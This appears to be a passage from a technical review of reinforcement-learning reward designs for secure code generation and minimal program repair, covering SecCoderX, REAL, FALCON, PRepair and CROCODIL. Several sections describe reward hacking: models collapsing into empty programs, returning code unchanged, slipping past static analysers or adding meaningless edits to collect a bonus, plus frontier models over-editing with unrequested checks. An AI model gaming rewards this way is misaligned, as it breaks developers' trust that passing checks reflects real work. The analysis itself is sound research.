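Wu and colleagues intended the negative product to penalize secure but unusable outputs, especially empty ones. It does, but it penalizes a long program with a good fix even more. Suppose a group contains the first program in the table, a vulnerable one in the band, a vulnerable one out of the band, and the secure one that is 80% longer and similar. Their advantages are +1.38, +0.29, −0.29 and −1.38, so training would discourage the long secure program most strongly.

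The damage may be limited, because any program in the band scores higher than any program far outside it, so training strongly favors staying inside. Short functions are the most likely exception. If the reference has five lines, the minimum that Wu and colleagues accepted, the band ends at seven lines. A fix that adds three lines makes the program 60% longer and scores −5.8 with $a = 0.7$, while leaving the vulnerability in place scores 2.

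Applying the product only when $\ell$ is positive would correct the order. Both long secure programs would then score 1, and the long vulnerable one would still score −1. The empty file would also score 1, less than the 2 points a vulnerable program in the band gets.

### Results against the original models

Wu and colleagues trained three models and tested them on two security benchmarks. They report the share of secure programs (safety), the average functionality score, and a combined measure called the effective safety rate (ESR):

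$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,s_i$$

Here $f_i$ is program $i$'s functionality score, from 0 to 1, and $s_i$ is 1 if the program is secure and 0 if it isn't. Suppose one program is secure and passes all its tests, another is secure and passes half, a third is secure but empty, and a fourth passes all its tests but is vulnerable. Safety is 75% and functionality is 62.5%, but ESR is only 37.5%, because the empty program and the vulnerable one both count as zero.

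The table gives averages over the two benchmarks, in percent. SafeCoder and ProSec are earlier methods of security training.

| Model | Training | Safety | Functionality | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | none | 44.0 | 39.4 | 20.0 |
| | ProSec | 46.5 | 20.7 | 11.6 |
| | SafeCoder | 50.0 | 30.9 | 17.2 |
| | SecCoderX | 49.0 | 41.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | none | 47.6 | 52.4 | 28.4 |
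| | ProSec | 43.1 | 23.5 | 13.1 |
| | SafeCoder | 44.4 | 37.7 | 19.5 |
| | SecCoderX | 55.4 | 51.0 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | none | 47.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| | ProSec | 48.3 | 37.2 | 20.5 |
| | SafeCoder | 43.7 | 40.4 | 20.2 |
| | SecCoderX | 54.0 | 56.3 | 35.8 |

SecCoderX has the highest ESR on all three models. Wu and colleagues describe the improvement over the original models as about 10%, a relative figure that corresponds to a rise of 2.0 to 3.5 points. Using a larger model made more difference, since Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had an ESR of 41.8 without any of this training.

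The models largely kept their ordinary coding ability. Pass@1 on HumanEval+ rose for all three, for example from 79.9% to 82.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The share of problems that this model solved within ten attempts fell slightly, from 92.7% to 90.9%. These two changes could mean that its answers became more consistent and less varied, although the 3-billion-parameter model improved on both measures.

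#### Two very different benchmarks

The averages combine benchmarks that measure security in different ways. *CWEval* (2025), by Peng, Cui and colleagues, has 119 tasks with tests for both function and security. The security tests run the program and look for harmful outcomes, such as an invalid memory access or a request that never finishes. As *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) explains, a program fails only if it behaves insecurely under attack, not because it looks like vulnerable code. CyberSecEval judges security with a static analyser and has no functional tests, so Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate each program's functionality from 0 to 5.

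| Model | CyberSecEval ESR, before | After | CWEval ESR, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.0 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.5 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.0 | 37.3 | 32.9 | 34.3 |

Every model improved clearly on CyberSecEval. On CWEval, which runs the programs, one model improved by 3.9 points, one improved by 1.4, and one got slightly worse. One CWEval task is worth about 0.84 points, so the last two changes are each smaller than two tasks.

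There are good reasons to trust CWEval more. When Peng and colleagues reran the analyser behind CyberSecEval on the benchmark's 1,916 vulnerable samples, it still flagged only 562, because it handled incomplete code poorly. They also show that a small rewrite can get past an analyser's rule without fixing the weakness.

One of the examples Wu and colleagues chose to illustrate their method raises a similar question. The task is to write a C function that adds a slash to the end of a string. The original model's code measured the string, allocated enough memory, and copied the text with `strcpy` and `strcat`, which don't check the size of the destination. The trained model's code measured the string once and copied exactly that many characters. It has 19 non-blank lines, compared with 15 in the original, which is well inside the band.

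The new code is safer, but Wu and colleagues describe the danger in the old code as a race, in which the string grows after the program measures it and before the program copies it. This is unlikely in most programs. An analyser that flags `strcpy` by name would still count the change as a full success.

The functionality ratings on CyberSecEval are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand and agreed with the vast majority. They also note that the two benchmarks rank the trained models similarly. But Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its own programs at 95.1%, the highest score of any model, while its programs scored only 35.3% on CWEval's tests. Some of that gap may come from output that the tests couldn't process.

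### SafeCoder and ProSec

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced SafeCoder, which adds security examples to the supervised training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The paper reports that about 90% of the resulting code was secure, roughly 30 percentage points more than without SafeCoder, with no loss on general benchmarks. *ProSec* (2024) works at a later stage of training, creating tasks that lead the model to write vulnerable code and then training it to prefer the fixed versions. It also reports no harm to the model's usefulness.

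Wu and colleagues found the opposite, with ESR falling by 14% to 54% relative to the original models. The two sets of results may be compatible. Peng and colleagues point out that earlier work measured function and security on separate tasks. The functional tasks were mostly algorithmic puzzles that involved little file handling or process creation, where security matters, so a model could do well on both kinds of benchmark and still fail to write code that is both secure and functional.

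CodeLlama shows this pattern under ProSec. Its pass@1 on HumanEval+ was 26.0% before and after training. On CyberSecEval, safety rose from 64.5% to 77.0% while functionality fell from 36.3% to 13.9%. The training would have looked successful if judged only by HumanEval+ and the safety score.

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the finding about SafeCoder. Applying SafeCoder to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lowered the share of CWEval programs that were both correct and secure from 28.9% to 19.2% in C and C++, and from 45.0% to 43.5% in Python. The same model improved on CyberSecEval, from 61.9% to 70.8%.

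The comparison with ProSec is less even. No ProSec-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen had been released, so Wu and colleagues trained one using data that ProSec's creators had prepared for CodeLlama. This puts the Qwen version at a disadvantage, because ProSec is meant to target the weaknesses of the particular model it trains. The CodeLlama results don't have this problem.

### Removing one term at a time

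To measure what each part of the reward contributes, Wu and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, removing one part at a time. The table shows the change from the full method, in points, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Part removed | Safety | Functionality | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| vulnerability reward | −5.95 | +3.38 | −2.61 |
| length | −5.73 | +0.82 | −2.30 |
| tree similarity | +1.97 | −5.55 | +0.54 |
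| format | +1.39 | −1.67 | +0.61 |

The ablation covers one model, with a single result for each version, so it doesn't directly measure how much the numbers vary between training runs. The row without the format reward gives a rough estimate of that variation. The original model already formats nearly all its answers correctly, so the format reward is almost the same for every rollout and should cancel in GRPO. Removing it still moved every column by more than half a point. On CWEval, functionality dropped by 3.7 points and three more programs were secure.

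By that standard, the small gains in safety and ESR after removing the similarity term could easily be noise. The accompanying 5.55-point loss in functionality and the effects of removing the length term are harder to dismiss as noise.

#### What the similarity term preserved

Wu and colleagues conclude that the similarity term preserves functionality. The functionality scores support this, but ESR, which they introduce as the measure that matters in practice, rose slightly overall without the term. It rose from 34.3 to 37.0 on CWEval and fell from 37.3 to 35.7 on CyberSecEval.

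The functionality score is the sum of the functionality of secure programs (the ESR) and the functionality of vulnerable ones.

| Benchmark | Version | Functional and secure (ESR) | Functional but vulnerable | Total functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | full | 34.3 | 21.8 | 56.1 |
| CWEval | no similarity | 37.0 | 10.0 | 47.0 |
| CyberSecEval | full | 37.3 | 19.2 | 56.5 |
| CyberSecEval | no similarity | 35.7 | 18.8 | 54.5 |

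On CWEval, removing the similarity term lowered functionality by 9 points. The entire loss came from vulnerable programs, while the number of working secure programs rose slightly. The term therefore mostly kept vulnerable code working there. This is arguably harmful because, as Peng and colleagues note, developers easily spot and discard code that doesn't work but often miss vulnerabilities in code that does.

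On CyberSecEval, the loss was much smaller and came mostly from secure programs, which fits Wu and colleagues' interpretation better. The similarity term may also protect coding ability on tasks where security isn't an issue, but the ablation doesn't include HumanEval+ or MBPP+. The experiment gives fair evidence that the similarity term preserves working code in general, but almost none that it produces more code that is both working and secure.

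#### The puzzling effect of length

Removing the length term eliminated nearly all the benefit of security training. Safety fell to 48.3%, barely above the original model's 47.6%, while functionality rose slightly. This was unexpected because the term was meant to stop the model from writing empty or drastically shortened programs. If the model had begun writing such programs without it, safety should have risen and functionality should have collapsed.

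Wu and colleagues suggest that the length term keeps the search close to the original answer, which favours local fixes. Without it, the space of possible programs may be too large. This is plausible, but a model that is free to change length could also drift towards programs that the detector wrongly accepts and that score poorly on the security benchmarks. Comparing the detector's verdicts with the benchmark results at the end of that run would help distinguish the two explanations.

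It is also unclear exactly what this version removed, because $\ell$ appears twice in the formula. Setting $\ell$ to 0 everywhere deletes the product, including the similarity term, and leaves only format and security. Replacing $\ell$ with 1 in the product keeps similarity. Under either reading, an empty file would score much higher than a vulnerable program, but surprisingly, the model apparently didn't exploit this.

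The row for the vulnerability reward has the same complication. When $v$ is 0, the product is also 0, so the model trained only on length and format. Its ESR was 33.2, close to the original model's 32.5, as expected from training with no information about security.

### REAL: tests instead of a reference

REAL, the method whose early runs produced empty programs and comments, solves the same problem without a length or similarity term. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined a static analyser with unit tests:

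$$r = \alpha\,r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{function}}$$

The quality reward is 1 if the analyser finds no defect and 0 otherwise, and the function reward is the share of tests passed. A program that doesn't run gets −1. The analyser traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without being cleaned first. For maintainability tasks, the quality reward comes from MyPy, a type checker for Python.

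With equal weights, an empty file that counts as running would earn 0.5, the same as a vulnerable program that passes every test. A correct and secure program earns 1, so the formula rewards it more than an empty file, but the model could still learn to write empty programs for hard tasks.

Yao and colleagues compared the combined reward with each of its halves. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two sets of security tasks, one general (SecCodePLT+) and one about database queries (SafeSQL). "Works" means the program passed all its unit tests.

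| Reward | SecCodePLT+ works | Secure | Both | SafeSQL works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| tests | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| analyser | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| both | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on tests alone reduced the share of programs with secure database code from 88.2% to 5.9%. Pasting the user's input straight into a query gives the right answer on ordinary test data, so the tests did not penalize it. The combined reward kept nearly all the benefit of each of its two parts.

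In the third row, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the analyser alone kept its functionality almost unchanged without a length term. But a 0.5-billion-parameter model's functionality fell from 19.7% to 4.4% on the maintainability tasks, while its quality score reached 99.8%. Together with the SecCoderX run without the length term, these results suggest that collapse into degenerate programs depends heavily on the model and the tasks. A stronger model may succeed often enough with real programs that it never starts producing degenerate ones. However, Yao and colleagues did see the collapse, so a trainer would be unwise to rely on a stronger model to avoid it.

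These security scores are weak evidence because they come from the same kind of analyser that supplied the reward. The same problem affects another experiment, where basing the reward on the analyser's output gave better security scores than basing it on security tests.

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent test in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with REAL's analyser, a learned model that scores security from the code, and their own method, FALCON. In FALCON, a language model writes attack scripts, the system runs them against the program, and a verifier checks the results. Every model improved on its own training reward, but those trained with FALCON did best on separate tests of working, secure code. Adding FALCON to either of the other rewards also worked better than that reward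 alone.

Their repeated-repair experiments, which involve no training, show how large the gap can be. GPT-5.4 mini revised its CWEval programs over five rounds, using feedback from one security checker at a time. When a language model judged the source code, the share of programs it considered secure rose by 16.0 points, but the share that passed CWEval's hidden tests for function and security didn't rise. With FALCON, the two figures rose by 33.3 and 25.2 points.

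SecCoderX's detector also judges source code, but the result may not fully apply to it because Wu and colleagues trained it specifically for that task. Still, the result makes the modest gains on CWEval less surprising.

During training, Le and colleagues' FALCON penalises a program only when an attack produces observable harm, because repeated false alarms could push a model towards over-defensive code that works less well. SecCoderX has no such safeguard, although its detector often raises false alarms.

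### When each design is available

The choice between these designs depends mostly on what exists for each training task.

| Available for each task | Possible reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| tests for function and security | both test results | SecureVibe |
| tests for function | tests plus an analyser or detector | REAL |
| code that can run, but no security tests | generated attacks for the security part | FALCON |
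| only the task description | detector plus length and similarity | SecCoderX |

*SecureVibe* (2026) uses the most direct reward, for agents that edit existing projects. A patch that passes both sets of tests earns 1, one that passes only the functional tests earns 0.5, and one that fails both gets −0.5. An agent that submits no patch gets −1, the lowest reward, so a length term isn't necessary to discourage doing nothing.

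Such tasks are scarce. REAL trained on 655 general security tasks and 339 database tasks, compared with the 24,000 in SecCoderX. The requirement that code can be run is also hard to meet when a task asks for a single function. SecCoderX avoids both requirements, but it assumes that the original answer was worth preserving.

Training could also reward individual tokens instead of the whole program. Quan and colleagues had a teacher model mark the parts of a program that implement security measures, and gave each marked token a small fixed bonus. On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, 38.5% of the resulting programs were correct and secure, compared with 26.9% with ordinary PPO. But like other rewards repeated at each token, these bonuses favour longer programs, which may contain more defensive code than the task needs. A length band like the one in SecCoderX would be a natural way to limit this.

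## Rewarding small edits in program repair

Many bugs are confined to a line or two, so most of the original code is usually worth preserving. Rewarding a model for staying close to that code discourages over-editing, which means changing more than the fix requires.

Training on tests alone can make over-editing worse. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, used ordinary GRPO to train models to repair Python and Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The reward depended only on whether the repair was correct. Accuracy rose during training, and so did the edit cost, which they define as

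$$D_{\text{EC}}(X,Y) = \frac{D(X,Y)}{|X|}$$

where $D(X,Y)$ is the number of lines one must insert, delete or replace to turn the faulty program $X$ into the repair $Y$, and $|X|$ is the number of lines in $X$. The edit cost eventually passed 0.6, or about six changed lines for every ten in the faulty program. This isn't surprising, since a complete rewrite and a one-word fix earn the same reward if both pass.

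One example in the PRepair paper is a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The faulty version rounded halves in the wrong direction but handled everything else correctly. A model trained with ordinary GRPO replaced the whole function with a shorter one, which still got negative halves wrong. A model trained with PRepair swapped `floor` and `ceil` on two lines and changed nothing else.

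### A penalty for the larger correct repairs

PRepair first has the model insert bugs into correct programs. It writes 32 faulty versions of each program, and the trainer keeps four that differ as much as possible, then discards any that still pass the tests. The model then learns to repair them. For a repair $i$, the reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\dfrac{D_i - \text{mean}(D)}{\text{std}(D)}\right) & \text{if it is correct and the group's pass rate is at least } \alpha \\ 1 & \text{if it is correct and the pass rate is lower} \\ 0 & \text{if it is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

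Here $D_i$ is the repair's edit cost, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the correct repairs in the group. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The calculation needs tests and the faulty program, but no reference fix.

Ke and colleagues evaluated the models with a new measure, fix$_p$@1, which is the share of repairs that pass every test and have an edit cost at most $p$ times that of the reference fix. At $p = 1$, a repair counts only if its edit cost is no higher than the reference fix's.

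| Model and language | Training | Pass@1 | fix₁@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | none | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| | GRPO | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| | PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Verilog | none | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| | GRPO | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| | PRepair | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Python | none | 53.8% | 33.7% |
| | GRPO | 80.5% | 34.3% |
| | PRepair | 79.1% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Verilog | none | 45.9% | 34.1% |
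| | GRPO | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| | PRepair | 52.6% | 37.4% |

PRepair matched or slightly beat GRPO's accuracy in three of the four cases, and its repairs were much smaller in all four. The Python results are more convincing because people wrote the bugs in that benchmark. For Verilog, language models inserted both the training and test bugs, and the correct programs came from the same dataset, so the trained model may have learned what inserted bugs tend to look like.

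PRepair may also reduce the variety of a model's attempts. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 86.5% of the Python problems within ten attempts before training, 88.4% after GRPO and 81.1% after PRepair.

#### Why a tiny penalty was enough

Ke and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the 7-billion-parameter model on Python.

| Threshold α | Penalty β | Pass@1 | fix₁@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
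| no penalty | – | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 90.7% | 81.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.8% | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 85.1% | 80.3% |

A penalty of at most 0.05 raised fix₁@1 by 34 points, probably because GRPO cancels the weight $\beta$ whenever all eight rollouts in a group pass. If each repair has a 90% chance of passing, all eight pass in about 43% of groups. When seven pass and one fails, the failure accounts for most of the spread in rewards, and at $\beta = 0.05$ edit size changes a correct repair's advantage by less than 0.2.

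Removing the threshold at this setting lowered pass@1 by only half a point, but the larger penalties did reduce accuracy. With GRPO, a very small weight is therefore a good starting point, as long as the model already solves many of the training problems.

One side effect is that the size of the difference between repairs doesn't affect the advantage. Suppose seven correct repairs each change one line and the eighth changes two. The eighth gets an advantage of about −2.65, the same as if it had changed 40 lines. That seems harsh for one extra line, which may well be useful.

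Smaller edits also make repair faster when software proposes stretches of the original code as the model's next output, which lets the model check several tokens at once. On Verilog, the untrained model generated 24.3 tokens per second this way. Training with PRepair raised the speed to 28.2, while training with ordinary GRPO, whose rewrites matched less of the original, lowered it to 15.9.

### Measuring unnecessary edits

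Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) studied over-editing in *When Models Edit Too Much* using bugs with a known correct fix. They took 400 Python functions from the BigCodeBench benchmark and inserted one or two small bugs into each, such as changing `<` to `<=` or shifting an index by one. They kept only functions that then failed their tests. The minimal fix is to reverse the change, which takes a single token in half the tasks and never touches more than two lines.

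If $C$ is the faulty program, $G$ the minimal fix and $M$ the model's repair, the excess edit distance is

$$E(M) = d(M,C) - d(G,C)$$

where $d$ is the number of token edits between two programs divided by the length of the longer one, after removing comments and formatting. For a 100-token function with one wrong token, $d(G,C)$ is 0.01. A repair that replaces 21 tokens has a distance of 0.21 and an excess of 0.20.

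An excess of 0 means the repair is as large as the minimal fix, though it may change different tokens. Because $d$ can't exceed 1, each added token raises the excess by less than the one before. Correcting the wrong token and adding 100 others gives an excess of about 0.50, and adding 900 instead of 100 raises it only to about 0.89.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. When most of them preferred one repair, excess distance matched their choice 94.8% of the time on ease of review and 96.9% on faithfulness to the original code. Cognitive complexity, a measure of added branching and nesting, matched it only 72.7% and 69.2% of the time. The sample is small, but the evidence is much better than for most similarity scores used as rewards.

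A high excess score doesn't always mean that a repair contains unnecessary edits. In a separate check of 100 passing repairs with high scores, a reviewer found unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17. The other 4 were unclear.

Even strong models often over-edited. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91.2% of the functions with an average excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 repaired 82.3% with an average excess of 0.30. Newer models have since replaced both. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to fix a one-line bug, adding input checks and data conversions that no test required.

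The group also had GPT-5.5 classify 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% rewrote how data moved through the function, and 35% changed its outputs or side effects. The last category is the most worrying, because those changes in behaviour passed the tests. Different labelling models also agreed least on this category.

### Training with the excess distance

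Zhu and colleagues then used excess distance as a reward:

$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - 1.0 \times E(M) & \text{if the repair passes its tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails or cannot be parsed} \end{cases}$$

A minimal fix receives a reward of 0.1. A passing repair with an excess of 0.3 receives −0.2, the same as a failure, and one with a larger excess receives less. In the 100-token function, a repair reaches an excess of 0.3 when it replaces about 31 tokens.

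This is a much stronger preference than PRepair's, which always scores a correct repair above an incorrect one. Suppose the model can either attempt a minimal fix that works with probability $p$, or write a larger repair that always works and has an excess of $E$. The minimal attempt earns $0.3p - 0.2$ on average, so it has the higher expected reward when

$$p > 1 - \frac{E}{0.3}$$

At an excess of 0.15, a small edit that works just over half the time earns more reward on average than a larger repair that always works. Above 0.3, even a small edit that never works earns more than the larger repair.

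Two features reduce this risk. If every repair in a group fails, they all receive a reward of −0.2, so training doesn't favour the smallest failed edit. The formula also subtracts the size of the known fix, which allows larger edits for bugs that need them. But this requires a minimal fix for every task, which is easy to get only when the trainer inserted the bug.

#### Supervised, preference and reinforcement training

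The group trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,141 faulty programs, each with one to ten inserted bugs, and compared four methods. The first was ordinary supervised training on the minimal fixes. The second, also supervised, sampled eight repairs from the model and trained it on up to three of the smallest that passed. The third, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained the model to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest. The fourth was reinforcement learning with the reward above and 16 rollouts per program. The last column gives LiveCodeBench scores, on which the untrained model reached 32.6%.

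| Training | Pass@1, familiar bug types | Pass@1, new bug types | Excess, new bug types | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised, minimal fixes | 0.932 | 0.458 | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| supervised, own small repairs | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Imitating minimal fixes mostly taught the model to reverse the kinds of bug it had seen. On 20 new kinds, its success rate fell by half. On those bugs, reinforcement learning had almost the same pass@1 as DPO (0.782 against 0.787), with slightly more than half the excess editing. It was also the only method that didn't reduce general coding ability.

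In a second experiment, where each program had exactly one bug, reinforcement learning reduced the model's excess by nearly three-quarters, from 0.089 to 0.024, and barely changed pass@1, which rose from 0.745 to 0.753. In the main experiment, reducing the number of rollouts from 16 to eight gave a pass@1 of 0.763 and an excess of 0.030, so the advantage over DPO didn't depend on sampling more repairs.

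Supervised training may do better if it distinguishes the code to keep from the code to change. In *PAFT*, Yang and Jin (2026) align each faulty program with its fix to identify the tokens to preserve, and use that information in training. Compared with ordinary supervised training, this raised pass@1 by up to a relative 65.6% and cut the average edit distance by up to 32.6%.

#### Which part of the reward mattered

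Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with other versions of the reward and tested each on the new bug types.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| correctness only | 0.735 | 0.189 |
| edit size only | 0.775 | 0.070 |
| edit size and cognitive complexity | 0.770 | 0.151 |
| correctness and edit size | 0.782 | 0.050 |

Adding an edit-size term to the correctness reward removed most of the excess editing and probably didn't hurt accuracy. With 400 test programs, a gap of two or three points in pass@1 could be due to chance, so the apparent gain of 4.7 points is weaker evidence than the drop in excess editing.

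The second row is puzzling because a reward based only on edit size should favour returning the faulty program unchanged, which gives an edit distance of zero. Zhu and colleagues explain the result by noting that correct solutions in this dataset have minimal edits, but even a minimal edit should earn less than no edit. The result would make more sense if failed repairs still received −0.2 in that run.

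Zhu and colleagues did not search widely over the weights. PRepair's results suggest that a much weaker penalty might work as well, although PRepair's group normalisation strengthened its penalty. Zhu and colleagues' method subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves the weight on edit size unchanged.

The group also tested the trained models on the single-method bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. The 4-billion-parameter model's repair rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0%, while its average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the repair rate fell from 14.9% to 14.5% and the average edit from 40.3 tokens to 34.5. The models therefore also made smaller edits on real bugs in another language, though both fixed few of them.

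### Asking for a small edit

Adding a sentence to the prompt takes much less compute than training. In their main benchmark, Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the end of the usual request. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a drop in every combination. Average pass@1 rose by 2.3 points, with gains in 40 of the 50.

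Stricter wording reduced the excess further on Qwen3-14B.

| Added instruction | Pass@1 | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.790 | 0.123 |
| keep as much as possible | 0.803 | 0.074 |
| find the bug, then fix it | 0.813 | 0.050 |
| make the smallest possible patch | 0.808 | 0.035 |
| change at most three lines | 0.793 | 0.024 |

Some of these scores are as good as the trained 4-billion-parameter model's, but the models and bugs differ, so we can't tell from them whether training helps much beyond a well-chosen instruction.

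Ke and colleagues had less success with prompting. On Python, asking the 7-billion-parameter model for minimal changes raised its fix₁@1 from 60.7% to 66.5%, far below the 81.6% it reached with PRepair. On Verilog, the same request raised GPT-4's fix₁@1 from 2.3% to 22.1% but lowered its pass@1 from 69.5% to 56.0%.

Given these mixed results, it makes sense to try an instruction first and measure both accuracy and edit size. A developer can also leave the instruction out when a larger change is welcome.

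### CROCODIL and the developer's own edit

A fixed penalty on edit size suits bugs that all need a tiny fix, but ordinary software changes vary much more in size. For *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) collected changes that developers had made to functions in Rust projects. They had models rewrite the original functions, then asked models to make the developers' changes to the rewritten code, to compare how a model edits its own code and another model's. Four open-weight models made larger edits to other models' code than to their own in 14 of 16 pairings, and seven of those differences were statistically significant.

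Their training method, also called CROCODIL, judges an edit's size against the developer's. If an edit changes $c$ characters and $l$ lines, its size is $D = (c+1)(l+1)$. The similarity reward is

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,D_m/D_h}$$

where $D_m$ is the size of the model's edit and $D_h$ the size of the developer's. The form and the value $\alpha = 0.33$ come from GR³, which compares lengths within a group instead. The execution reward is

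$$R_{\text{exec}} = 0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}}$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the code builds and 0 otherwise, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of previously failing tests that now pass. The total reward is $R_{\text{sim}} \times R_{\text{exec}}$, so even a small edit gets no reward if the code doesn't build.

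Suppose the developer changed 100 characters on four lines.

| Model's edit | Execution reward | Similarity reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, 50 characters on 2 lines | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| correct, same size as the developer's | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| correct, 200 characters on 8 lines | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| no change, and the code still builds | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The last row shows that returning the function unchanged can earn more than a correct edit once $D_m$ is about twice $D_h$. An unchanged function often fails to build because the developer's other changes no longer fit it, but a model that seldom succeeds still has an incentive to leave the function alone. A designer could remove this incentive by giving no execution reward unless the edit passes at least one new test.

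#### Results on Olmo3 7B

Zhong and colleagues compared five models and trained the most aggressive editor, Olmo3 7B, on 355 tasks. They tested the trained model against the untrained one and against a strict prompt with ten guidelines for keeping edits small. The table scales edit size on each task from 0, the smallest edit made by any of seven editors, to 1, the largest.

| Who wrote the code | All tests passed: untrained | Strict prompt | Trained | Edit size: untrained | Trained |
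|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 16.9% | 12.3% | 19.1% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 20.0% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.4% | 19.3% | 20.9% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Olmo3 7B itself | 24.1% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Training made the edits much smaller and improved the success rate on every model's code except Olmo3's own. On code by Qwen3.5, the average edit fell from 413 changed characters to 233.

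Part of this reduction came from the trained model returning the function unchanged, which it did in 19.94% of cases. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the similarity reward. The execution reward probably contributed as well, since it can give 0.6 for unchanged code.

The effect is smaller on tasks that both the untrained and the trained model completed. On those tasks, the average edit fell from 93 to 74 characters on Qwen3.5's code and from 157 to 106 on GPT-OSS's, but rose from 94 to 96 on Olmo3.1's. The relative measure fell in all three cases. So training probably made successful edits smaller, but by less than the reported halving suggests.

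The paper has no ablation of the reward. Without a model trained on the execution reward alone, it isn't possible to tell how much the similarity reward contributed to the higher success rates.

### Shortening a patch after it is written

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, train a separate small model to shorten finished patches instead of using a reward for small edits. They first examined 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. For the median system, successful patches changed 122% more code than the developers' patches for the same issues.

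They then attached the small model to four existing systems. Average patch size fell from 242% above the developers' to 4% above, and the systems resolved between 0 and 42 more issues than before. Other ways of shrinking the patches, including prompts, reduced the number of resolved issues by 49 to 217.

This approach suits large commercial models, which most users can't retrain, but it still has to balance patch size against correctness. When the group trained the small model only on shortened patches, the model simplified too aggressively, and a second stage of preference training recovered the lost correctness. The group also included patches that were already concise, so the model would learn to leave some patches unchanged.

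### When a small edit is the wrong goal

Zhu and colleagues limit their claims to local repairs and exclude refactoring and new features. A reward for passing tests with few edits is unsuitable for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour. The original program already passes its tests, so returning it unchanged earns the highest score. Training on refactoring would need a separate check that the code had been reorganised.

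New features require new code, and the right amount is hard to know in advance. CROCODIL's comparison with the developer's edit helps, but the developer's approach is only one of several. Penalising an edit's size is therefore safer than penalising its distance from a particular fix. In *BoostAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on scores that include a capped size penalty, so a very large edit loses no more than a moderately large one. Their main experiments don't test that penalty separately.

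A single change may also require edits in several places. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the developer had renamed an error type, and the function had to use the new name throughout. The untrained model made the replacement, but the trained model kept the old name in the return type and broke an unrelated line.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from Microsoft, describes the same need in code suggestions, where one edit can require another. For example, adding a message field to a form also requires changing the validation code some lines below. The developers tried a reward bonus for suggesting more edits, but the model learned to add meaningless ones, such as trivial comments.

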